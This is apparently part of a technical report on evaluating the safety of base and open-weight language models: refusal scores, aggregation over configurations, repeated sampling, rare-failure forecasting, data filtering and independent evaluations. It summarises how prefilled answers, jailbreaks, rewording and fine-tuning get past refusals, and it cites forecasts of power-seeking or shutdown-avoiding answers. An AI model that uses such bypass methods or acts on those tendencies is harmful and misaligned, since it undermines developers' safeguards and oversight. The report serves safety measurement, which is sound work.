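Pretraining costs far more than most companies can spend. Meta used 3.3 million GPU hours to pretrain the Llama 2 family, and Touvron and colleagues point out that other companies won't have to repeat that work. A company that wants a chatbot with its own rules can start from the base model and do only the later training. Researchers also start from base models. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), a paper on refusal training, used them in its main experiments so that nobody else's instruction data would affect the results.

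Some people also run base models as they are, normally with raw completion, which is an unusual condition for an instruction-tuned model. The download page for Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, a base model, gives sample commands that prompt it with "Once upon a time," at a temperature of 0.5. On the same page, Google DeepMind recommends a temperature of 1.0 for all uses, and its own code examples load the instruction-tuned version. The base model's default configuration is therefore unclear.

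Some developers do not release a base model. OpenAI released only a version of gpt-oss trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so there was no public base version to test separately.

### Why a refusal score means little

A base model's answer to a harmful request depends on what kind of document the request seems to come from. Let $t$ range over the possibilities, such as a chat transcript, a forum thread or a novel. A rough picture of the probability of a refusal is

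$$P(\text{refusal} \mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\, P(\text{refusal} \mid t, x)$$

Suppose refusals follow 90% of requests in chat transcripts and none in other text. If a base model assigns a 10% probability to the text being a chat transcript, it refuses 9% of the time. Adding an opening line that raises this probability to 95% raises the refusal rate to about 86%, with the same weights and the same request.

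Some base models often refuse harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the LessWrong forum, tested three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) on 100 harmful requests, and counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% and 3%.

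One likely cause of these refusals is that "base" models are no longer always trained on ordinary text alone. Commenters on the LessWrong post quoted Alibaba's report on Qwen2, which describes mixing instruction data into pretraining. Pretraining data from after 2022 may also contain ChatGPT's refusals. But this can't explain all the refusals, since LLaMA 1, which Meta trained on text from before ChatGPT, refused about half of the harmful requests. Many of its refusals were what *Base LLMs refuse too* calls "incompetent": the model claimed not to understand the request or not to be able to help. An incompetent refusal is poor evidence of safety, because a better prompt or a little training could turn it into an answer.

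The scores can also change greatly with the prompt. In the discussion below the post, one participant reported that Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the user and the assistant. It refused 100% when the prompt opened by describing a helpful, polite assistant, even though the description didn't instruct it to refuse anything. This was an informal check, and the model often wrote nonsense. But a developer could publish either figure for the same weights, and neither would help a buyer much in judging the model for her own use.

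### What to measure instead

Four kinds of test make more sense for a model that continues text.

| Measure | What the tester does | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic or false continuations | Supplies openings or questions and scores the text that follows | Sampling settings, and how often the answers are informative |
| Hazardous knowledge | Asks test questions on dangerous subjects | Number of worked examples in the prompt, and scores on harmless subjects |
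| Harmful compliance after worked examples | Shows the model a few completed question-and-answer pairs before the request | The rate with no examples and with several, and the share of incoherent answers |
| Capability after light fine-tuning | Trains the model briefly, then tests it | The data and computing power used |

Worked examples matter because a base model may not respond to a question as something to answer, even when it has the knowledge to do so. According to *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (2024), base models often reply to a direct question with "I don't know" or a simplistic answer, and a few examples in the prompt reveal more potential for misuse. Developers already use worked examples in capability tests. DeepSeek gave its base models up to 25 examples per question and published the number used for every benchmark.

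Base models' answers also need careful grading. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) includes cases in which a model's answers were so incoherent that the safety labels became unreliable. It also reports harmful content separately from compliance. This distinction matters for base models because one could follow a harmful question with abuse, which is harmful content but doesn't help the person asking.

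Light fine-tuning belongs on the list because most buyers will do it. It may also reveal more than prompting does. One evaluator in the LessWrong discussion said that models usually gave stronger answers to extreme requests after fine-tuning than when a prompt got past their refusals. This claim was based on personal experience, not published data, but it would be easy to test.

### Meta's results for Llama 2

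Meta tested its pretrained models on three public benchmarks. TruthfulQA measures how often answers are both truthful and informative, so uninformative answers don't raise the score. ToxiGen measures the share of outputs that an automatic metric classifies as toxic. BOLD compares the sentiment of text about different groups of people. Meta also reported the sampling settings for these tests (temperature 0.1, top-p 0.9), but not for Llama 2-Chat's human safety evaluation.

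| Size (Llama 1 / Llama 2) | Truthful and informative, Llama 1 | Truthful and informative, Llama 2 | Toxic, Llama 1 | Toxic, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B / 7B | 27.42% | 33.29% | 23.00% | 21.25% |
| 13B / 13B | 41.74% | 41.86% | 23.08% | 26.10% |
| 33B / 34B | 44.19% | 43.45% | 22.57% | 21.19% |
| 65B / 70B | 48.71% | 50.18% | 21.77% | 24.60% |

Larger models were generally more truthful but not less toxic, and two of the four Llama 2 models were more toxic than their predecessors. On BOLD, sentiment became more positive for many of the groups. Meta suspected that the toxicity scores reflected its decision not to filter the pretraining data aggressively. It estimated that only about 0.2% of the documents were likely to be toxic, so the much higher rates in the table are probably due in large part to the benchmark's prompts.

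Meta left that material in deliberately. It wanted Llama 2 to be useful for tasks like detecting hate speech, and it worried that heavy filtering could remove text about some demographic groups. It also observed that models pretrained on less filtered data needed fewer examples to learn safe behaviour later. Meta therefore told users to deploy the base models only after significant safety tuning. The benchmarks give these users a baseline for toxicity and falsehoods, but they don't cover hazardous knowledge or harmful requests.

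### Two releases from 2026

Google DeepMind published Gemma 4 in five sizes, each in pretrained and instruction-tuned variants. The base model's download page has a model card that covers the whole family. On that card, Google DeepMind labels the capability scores as results for instruction-tuned models but does not label the safety results, which it states without figures. It reports "minimal policy violations" across all model sizes in tests without safety filters. It also says that the models keep unjustified refusals low, which suggests that it tested the instruction-tuned versions. A reader downloading the base model could easily take these as claims about the base weights unless the card includes a sentence naming the tested version.

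*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports base-model scores on 24 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, mathematics and long documents, but none of them is a safety test. The report's table of contents lists no safety section for the finished models either. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, the larger V4 base model scored 55.2%, compared with 28.3% for the base version of DeepSeek-V3.2. Knowledge of dangerous subjects may have grown too, but a general test can't show whether it did.

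Two releases are too few to estimate an industry-wide rate. But both come from major developers, and neither includes a safety figure that someone building on the base model could use.

### Filtering the pretraining data

Refusals and external filters can't protect a base model, but developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of it by removing the relevant documents before training starts. Casper and colleagues note that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that removing it afterwards is difficult.

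*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested pretraining data filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering took less than 1% of total training compute and lowered the models' scores on proxies for biological-weapons knowledge about as well as existing safeguards added after pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites findings that undoing this protection takes orders of magnitude more fine-tuning compute.

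Filtering has clear limits. The *Deep Ignorance* models could still use harmful information in the prompt, and the filter discarded many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field. It works less well for niche topics or for tendencies such as toxicity, and it may be a poor fit for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss.

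This makes Meta's choice to leave toxic text in the data look more reasonable. The text helps people build hate speech detectors, and removing it might not have produced a durable safeguard. The same argument doesn't apply to detailed material on biological weapons, which few ordinary applications need.

It is unclear how well filtering works at the largest scale. In one study cited by the protein-model paper, filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models, but the largest model tested had only 1.8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, nearly 900 times as many. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

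A developer that relies on filtering should publish what it removed, how much it removed, and how the filtered model scored on the removed subject. Google DeepMind says it filtered Gemma 4's data for child sexual abuse material, personal information, quality and safety, but doesn't give amounts. DeepSeek describes removing auto-generated and templated web pages, which is filtering for quality. A filtered model's score is also hard to interpret without an unfiltered model for comparison. Training a second full-size model would be too expensive, but training two small models, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data, would give some indication of the filter's effect.

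### Is testing the instruction-tuned version enough?

For dangerous capabilities, testing only the finished model can be enough. It shares its pretraining with the base model, and the later training usually adds skill. DeepSeek, for example, trained more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding and distilled them into the finished model. The finished model is therefore probably more capable than the base model, and most wrongdoers would find it easier to use. If it still can't do something dangerous after a developer removes its refusals, the base model is unlikely to do better. OpenAI ran this kind of test when it adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss. An ordinary refusal test isn't enough, because the finished model can refuse to share knowledge that the base model would readily supply.

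The argument is much weaker for everyday behaviour. A company that builds its own chatbot from a base model gets none of the developer's refusal training, so it can learn almost nothing about its own product from a low harmful compliance rate for the official chat version. The base and finished models can even differ in precision. DeepSeek offers the smaller V4 base model in a mainly 8-bit format, but it trained the finished models to run with some weights at 4 bits.

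Toxicity, truthfulness and hazardous-knowledge scores would help people building products choose a base model. They have to choose before they have a product to test, and they usually can't inspect the pretraining data. Developers might reply that whoever finishes the product should test it, and Meta said much the same about Llama 2. That is fair for the finished product, but those tests come too late to inform the choice of base model. For a developer that already runs two dozen capability benchmarks on its base model, adding three or four more would take little extra work.

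## How can results over many configurations be summarised?

The same test results can give a harmful compliance rate of 3.3%, 24%, 60% or 72%, depending on how the developer combines them. Each figure can be correct, because each measures something different. A developer who tests several configurations should therefore publish the rate for each one and the formula used to calculate any headline figure.

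### Four ways to combine the results

Let $h(x,c)$ be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to request $x$ under configuration $c$. With the weights fixed, $R(w,c)$ shortens to $R(c)$, the average over the $N$ requests in the test set:

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x h(x,c)$$

A tester with several values of $R(c)$ can take an average weighted by assumed use, where $\pi_c$ is the assumed share of use under configuration $c$ and the shares add up to 1:

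$$\sum_c \pi_c\, R(c)$$

A quantile over configurations, $Q(q)$, is the smallest rate $r$ such that the configurations with $R(c) \le r$ make up at least a share $q$ of the total. The median is $Q(0.5)$. The last two summaries both look for the worst case:

$$\text{worst single configuration} = \max_c R(c), \qquad \text{worst case per request} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \max_c h(x,c)$$

For the worst single configuration, the tester picks one configuration for all requests, whereas for the worst case per request, the tester may pick a different one each time. The per-request figure can never be lower. For any configuration $c'$, $\max_c h(x,c) \ge h(x,c')$ holds for every request, so averaging the maximum over requests gives at least $R(c')$. This includes the case where $c'$ is the worst single configuration. The two figures are equal when one configuration is the worst for every request.

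Suppose a developer sends a model 100 harmful requests under each of three configurations: the recommended setup, no system prompt, and a prefilled answer. For simplicity, assume the model always answers a given request the same way under a given configuration, so $h$ is either 0 or 1. The model complies with 2, 10 and 60 requests respectively.

| Summary | Result | Question it answers | What it hides |
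|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted 90/9/1 | 3.3% | How often does the model comply in use, if the shares are right? | The 60%, and the guesswork in the shares |
| Plain average | 24% | What is the rate for a configuration drawn at random from the list? | The tester's choice of list |
| Median | 10% | What is the rate in a middling setup? | Everything worse than the middle |
| Worst single configuration | 60% | How much can someone get with one setup for everything? | Requests that succeed only under another setup |
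| Worst case per request | 60–72% | How much can someone get by switching setups? | The effort of finding the right setup |

The weighted average is $0.90 \times 2 + 0.09 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 60 = 3.3\%$. The worst case per request depends on how much the successful requests overlap across configurations. If the 60 requests that succeeded with a prefill include all those that succeeded under the other configurations, it is 60%. If no request succeeded under more than one configuration, it is $2 + 10 + 60 = 72\%$. Readers can't calculate it from the three rates alone, so the developer has to publish it or release the results for each request.

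The weighted average comes closest to what a regulator wants to know about actual use, but it depends heavily on the weights. These should be each configuration's share of harmful requests rather than its share of all use, because people with harmful requests are more likely than others to choose a configuration in which the model answers them. If people sent 50% of harmful requests under the recommended setup, 10% without a system prompt and 40% with a prefill, the average would be 26%. Since the true shares are unknown, a developer who publishes a weighted average should show it for several sets of weights.

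A plain average avoids guessing the weights only by giving every configuration the same weight. The developer could also lower it without changing the model. Adding five slight variations of the recommended setup, each with a rate of 2%, would reduce the average from 24% to about 10%.

A high quantile suits an application builder who will write her own system prompt and doesn't yet know how well it will work. She could look at the 95% quantile over many plausible prompts, which is the rate that only the worst 5% of them exceed. But quantiles are a poor guide to hostile use. With the 90/9/1 weights, even the 99% quantile is only 10%, because the prefill accounts for just 1% of use.

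Other kinds of evaluation already use several of these summaries. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with many paraphrases of each instruction, and proposed different metrics for people who develop models and people who build on them. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a version of the worst case per request, taking the lowest score over eleven wordings of each request and averaging those scores. Larger models had better average scores but were no more robust to rewording.

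### Repeated attempts

A user can also keep the configuration and simply ask again. The calculation for 115 attempts in the prefill tests works for any number of tries $k$ and any probability $p$ per try:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A failure with a 1% chance per try has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 independent tries. For any small per-try chance $p$, the chance over $1/p$ tries is also close to 63%, so a one-in-a-million failure is more likely than not to appear within a million tries.

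The formula applies to a single request. Putting the average rate for a whole test set into it can badly overstate the result. Suppose the model complies with 1% of 100 requests on average. If every request has a 1% chance per try, 100 tries each will produce a harmful answer to about 63 of them. But if the model always complies with one request and never with the other 99, any number of tries will produce a harmful answer to just one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with this by letting the probability vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected share of requests with at least one harmful answer in $k$ tries is then

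$$1 - \frac{B(\alpha,\ \beta + k)}{B(\alpha,\ \beta)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. A tester can estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from a modest number of tries per request and then calculate the result for a larger $k$.

Repetition has a large effect on real models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five instruction-tuned models. They compared one answer under greedy decoding with 10,000 answers at a temperature of 1.0.

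| Model | Harmful answer under greedy decoding | At least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models can also change with the number of samples. With few samples, Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5 7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it answered more. Few people would ask 10,000 times by hand, but a script can easily do so on downloaded weights, so the right $k$ depends on which users the reader is worried about.

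Comparing figures with different values of $k$ can lead to false conclusions. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that sampling settings affect safety. For each request, Huang and colleagues drew eight answers under each of 49 sampling configurations and picked the one of the 392 that looked most harmful. They reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2-Chat 13B. The rival attack scored 31%, but with only one answer per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

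Chouldechova and colleagues then drew 49 answers per request under each configuration. The average chance that a single answer was harmful stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 rose with temperature, because more requests moved from almost no chance of a harmful answer to a small one. The sampling settings therefore matter much more to someone who asks repeatedly than to someone who asks once.

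In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2-Chat 7B, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, the grader counted at least one answer as harmful. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same requests scored 88% with about 50 tries, using a different grader. (Many of the requests were not really harmful, such as one about how adult websites charge for subscriptions.) Jailbreak tests therefore need the same control as prefill tests, which is to repeat the plain request as many times as the jailbreak is tried.

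Repetition also magnifies grading errors. If $\alpha$ is now the true rate of harmful answers, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches and FPR the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each model. The same could happen with two configurations of one model, if one of them produces longer or less coherent answers.

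A grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as failures when each is sampled 10,000 times, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The grader in the Angell study probably had a lower error rate than this on OLMo 3. If the 17.9% of requests marked as failures were all false alarms, spread evenly over the requests, the grader would have wrongly flagged only about one answer in 50,000. Its error rate on the Llama models could be higher.

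### When the tester sees no failures

A result of 0% doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 100 tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. The uncertainty is much greater for small categories. Larsen found no unstable labels among 15 requests about self-harm, but by the same calculation the true share could be as high as 18%.

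The bound covers only the kind of tests that the developer ran. If the 100 tests were single answers to 100 different requests, it applies to the average over similar requests under that configuration. If they were 100 answers to one request, it applies only to that request. Clean results under the recommended system prompt, however many there are, give no upper bound for the model without that prompt.

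### Why the worst result rises with the number of configurations

Testing more configurations can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged. Part of the rise is real, because a longer search may find a truly worse setup. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured how much accuracy varied with trivial formatting choices such as colons and capital letters. It estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would widen the gap between the best and worst by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. Reports should therefore give the number of configurations tried alongside any worst-case figure.

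The rest of the rise is due to chance. Suppose 20 configurations all have a true rate of 10%, and the developer tests each one once on 100 requests. Chance alone will spread the measured rates over several percentage points, and the highest will be about 16% on average. If the developer publishes that figure, it will make one configuration look more dangerous than it is.

The remedy is to choose the worst configuration using one set of results, then measure it again with new answers, preferably to new requests. In this example, the second measurement would average 10%. A retest matters most when the rates for different configurations are a few points apart, as they often are for sampling settings. It is unlikely to change the conclusion about a prefill that raises the rate from almost zero to 90%.

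Luck distorts the worst case per request much more. In the same example, if every request has a 10% chance of a harmful answer under every configuration, the true worst case per request is also 10%. But a developer who draws one answer per configuration and counts a request as failed if any of the 20 answers is harmful will report $1 - 0.9^{20} = 88\%$. That figure correctly measures what 20 tries can achieve, but not the effect of changing the configuration, since asking 20 times under the default would have worked equally well. To separate that effect from luck, the developer can pick the worst-looking configuration for each request and then draw new answers to that request under that configuration. The result will tend to be slightly too low, because the first round will sometimes pick the wrong configuration.

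### Estimating many configurations from a few runs

Testing 100 configurations on 1,000 requests takes 100,000 answers. Two methods developed for accuracy benchmarks need far fewer. PromptEval estimates the whole distribution of scores across configurations, while FormatSpread searches for the lowest and highest scores.

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, based PromptEval on the statistics of school exams, where examiners may need to compare pupils who sat different questions. The tester runs a small, balanced selection of prompt–question pairs and fits a model such as

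$$P(\text{correct answer to question } j \text{ with prompt } i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ measures how well the prompt works and $\beta_j$ how hard the question is. The fitted model fills in the pairs that the tester skipped. On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated quantiles over 100 prompt templates for the cost of running two templates in full. Over three benchmarks, the cost was two to four full runs. The median often needed only 200 answers, but extreme quantiles were harder and took more.

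Maia Polo and colleagues suggest the median for typical performance, the 95% quantile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile for ordinary users who write poor prompts. For harmful compliance, higher scores are worse, so the high quantiles describe the worst cases. These quantiles are also harder to estimate with PromptEval.

That study did not test refusals, and the simple model above may not fit them. It assumes that a prompt that raises the odds of success on one question raises them equally on all others. A persona prompt could plausibly weaken refusals about crime but leave those about self-harm intact. A developer could check whether the model fits refusals by running a few configurations in full and comparing the results with the estimates.

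Reporting results separately for each topic would also help. On MMLU, a model's average over all 57 subjects changed relatively little between templates, but within a subject the best and worst templates typically differed by about ten points. A safety average over many categories could likewise change little while the results for individual categories vary much more.

FormatSpread, a method from Sclar and colleagues, estimates the spread, which is the best format's score minus the worst's. It tests formats in small batches, keeps a running estimate for each, and spends more of the budget on formats that look likely to be the best or the worst. With 320 formats and 2,500 questions, testing 5% of the format-question combinations came within two points of the true spread. With a budget of 51,200 answers, the method came within one point, compared with four points when every format got an equal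 share. A developer who wants only the worst configuration could search only for the lowest score, then retest the configuration that produced it.

Sclar and colleagues also found that similar formats don't reliably produce similar scores. When they changed a format in two small steps, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what chance would produce. So if two chat templates give good results, a developer can't assume that one in between will too.

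### Forecasting rare failures

Even a large test set is tiny compared with the number of requests that a popular model receives. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures over many more requests than a developer can test. If request $i$ has probability $p_i$ of producing the behaviour, they define three risks over $n$ requests:

- Worst-query risk is the largest probability, $\max_i p_i$.
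- Behaviour frequency is the share of requests for which $p_i$ exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure with one answer per request, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$.

All three can depend heavily on the few requests with the highest probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and other rare events, suggests that for large $n$

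$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-s}$$

with constants $C$ and $s$ that the tester fits to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase, the figure will be about 0.2% for the worst request in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

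Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the settings for worst-query risk, 72% of the forecasts were that close. Their method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the errors must have been very large.

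For most of these forecasts, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of sampling many answers. That probability doesn't count other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test with repeated sampling, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would produce harmful instructions in more than half of its answers.

In another experiment, they varied the system prompt, so they were forecasting over configurations. They generated 100,000 system prompts for ordinary jobs in areas such as sales and medicine, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They used at most 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer over up to 90,000. Their forecasts had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.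 Their average error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no tested prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

A similar forecast could help an open-weight developer estimate how badly the model might behave with the thousands of system prompts that companies will write for it. It would be of little use for predicting behaviour under attack, because the method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. For example, a sample of prompts for office assistants contains no information about how the model behaves when an attacker prefills its answer.

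Angell and colleagues replaced the shortcut with direct estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. They drew answers $y$ from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_i \mid x)}{P_{\text{altered}}(y_i \mid x)}\; J(y_i)$$

Here $J(y_i)$ is 1 if the grader judges the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. An answer that is 100 times more likely under the altered model counts for a hundredth as much. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The method needs access to the weights, which any tester of an open-weight model has. So far it has been tested only on short exchanges with models that don't reason before answering.

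Angell and colleagues used these estimates, which need less computation, to test 25 innocent rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Because each worst case was the highest of 25 estimates, they checked the worst rewordings with ordinary sampling, and the results agreed. They also used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. But both groups contained rewordings of the same requests, which makes this an easier test than predicting results for new requests.

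### The safety gap

All the summaries so far count how often a model complies, without considering whether it knows anything dangerous. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from FAR.AI, combine the two. They multiply a model's accuracy $A$ on questions about hazardous subjects by its compliance rate $K$ on dangerous requests, and call the product its effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the difference after someone removes the safeguards, which changes the weights from $w$ to $w'$:

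$$\text{gap} = A(w')\,K(w') - A(w)\,K(w)$$

The toolkit measures accuracy with WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless, and the toolkit takes the model's most probable option as its answer, so a refusal can't be mistaken for ignorance. It measures compliance with 1,111 open-ended dangerous requests on the same subjects.

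On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama 3 model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it typically raised compliance from less than 5% to as much as 95%. If two models with accuracies of 55% and 85% both went from 3% compliance to 90%, their gaps would be 0.48 and 0.74. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap grew with model size in both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A developer who tested only the original versions would have missed this, because the effective dangerous capability of those versions stayed roughly constant as size increased.

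The product is a rough measure. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25% by guessing, and with 90% compliance it would have an effective dangerous capability of 0.23. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product will be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. The product also misses a loss of quality, since removing safeguards by fine-tuning made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 points worse but barely changed the multiple-choice scores.

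The two factors may not cover the same knowledge either. According to the paper, a language model generated the dangerous requests from a list of topics. But *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, describes the biology requests as rephrased WMDP questions, in which case compliance and accuracy would cover more of the same knowledge.

The safety gap measures the effect of changing a model's weights, but a developer could also multiply compliance rate by accuracy for an adversarial configuration, if it measures both under that configuration. Some prefills sharply reduce a model's accuracy, so multiplying the compliance rate with a prefill by the accuracy without one would exaggerate the danger.

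For a release decision, the two products are more useful than the difference between them. The difference would be about zero both for a model that complied with every dangerous request from the start and for one whose safeguards nobody could remove.

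## Which settings do independent evaluators use, and what do they find?

Independent tests of open-weight models mostly vary the requests and leave the configuration near its default. Even so, outside testers have found that OpenAI's gpt-oss models answer from about 6% to 97% of harmful requests, depending on the test. FAR.AI also varied the configuration of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* reports that prefilling the model's answer raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%.

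### Weights or a hosted service

An evaluator can download an open-weight model or send requests to a company that runs it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, downloads them. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it took the weights of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that June, from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It warns that tests through the developer's service or another host may give different results, especially on safeguards. It also ran DeepSeek's weights itself in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. (The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* notes.)

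Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, made the same choice for the Safety Index it launched on 1 December 2026. It runs open weights locally without safety classifiers and tests closed models through their developers' own services, to simulate what a motivated person could do with each model (*Toward a safer future*, 2026).

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, instead tested GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* concluded from this one evaluation that open models in general are a few months behind on capability and far behind on safety, and that no lab can enforce a guardrail once people have the weights. The last point is correct, but a test through a hosted service can't measure how much it matters.

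The main obstacle for outside testers is the host's filter. They usually don't know what share of harmful answers it blocks, so they can't work out how often the model would give harmful answers without it. DeepSeek, by contrast, could report R1's results with and without its own filter.

A host can also refuse prefilled answers, raw completion or unusual temperatures, so a tester who depends on that host can't test them. It may add a system prompt or serve a compressed copy of the model, and it can change either without telling anyone. A filter lowers the measured rate, but a badly implemented chat template could raise it.

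A hosted test is the better guide for a company that plans to buy access to Z.ai's service, because it includes the filter and hidden settings that will affect the company's product. But if evaluators don't name the host and give the test date, readers will assume the result describes the weights themselves.

### System prompt, precision and reasoning

CAISI gives a fairly full account of how it ran GLM-5.2. It used Z.ai's recommended system prompt, temperature, top-p and length limits, and set thinking to the maximum. It chose an 8-bit copy over the 16-bit original because Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version. Its safeguard results therefore apply to a configuration very close to the default.

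CAISI checked for setup errors by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. This is good evidence that the model was working properly, but weaker evidence about refusals, which can shift while ability stays the same. Kaya's tests suggest that 8-bit rounding has little effect on the overall rate of harmful answers, so a shift in refusals is probably a small concern here.

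The capability results show that a prompt can affect scores even when the evaluator is careful. On mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without an answer format that Z.ai supplies. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompts, supporting software and token budgets. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, CAISI reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2, with a margin of 0.9 points, in its own report and 24.4% in a joint report with the UK's AI Security Institute later that month.

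For its HELM Safety leaderboard, Stanford ran XSTest, the test of false refusals, on 81 models without a system prompt, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*. This treats every model alike and measures open models in a condition any downloader can create. But a company that follows the developer's instructions would learn more from CAISI's approach. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, printed each model's reasoning level beside its name. Doing the same in OpenAI's safety tables would take almost no space and would answer one of the open questions about them.

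### Attacks, attempts and graders

Evaluators can run very different tests with the same requests. HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests, which its creators combined with 16 attack methods. HELM Safety sends the requests directly and uses a different grader, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* explains. A "HarmBench score" could therefore come from a test that used all 16 attack methods or none.

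CAISI wrote 30 cybersecurity requests with an openly malicious purpose. It sent them to each model plainly, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. This makes for a fairer comparison than using the same jailbreak throughout, which might happen to suit one model. But because 30 requests is a small sample, a model that complied with none of them could still have a true compliance rate as high as 9.5% (the 95% upper bound).

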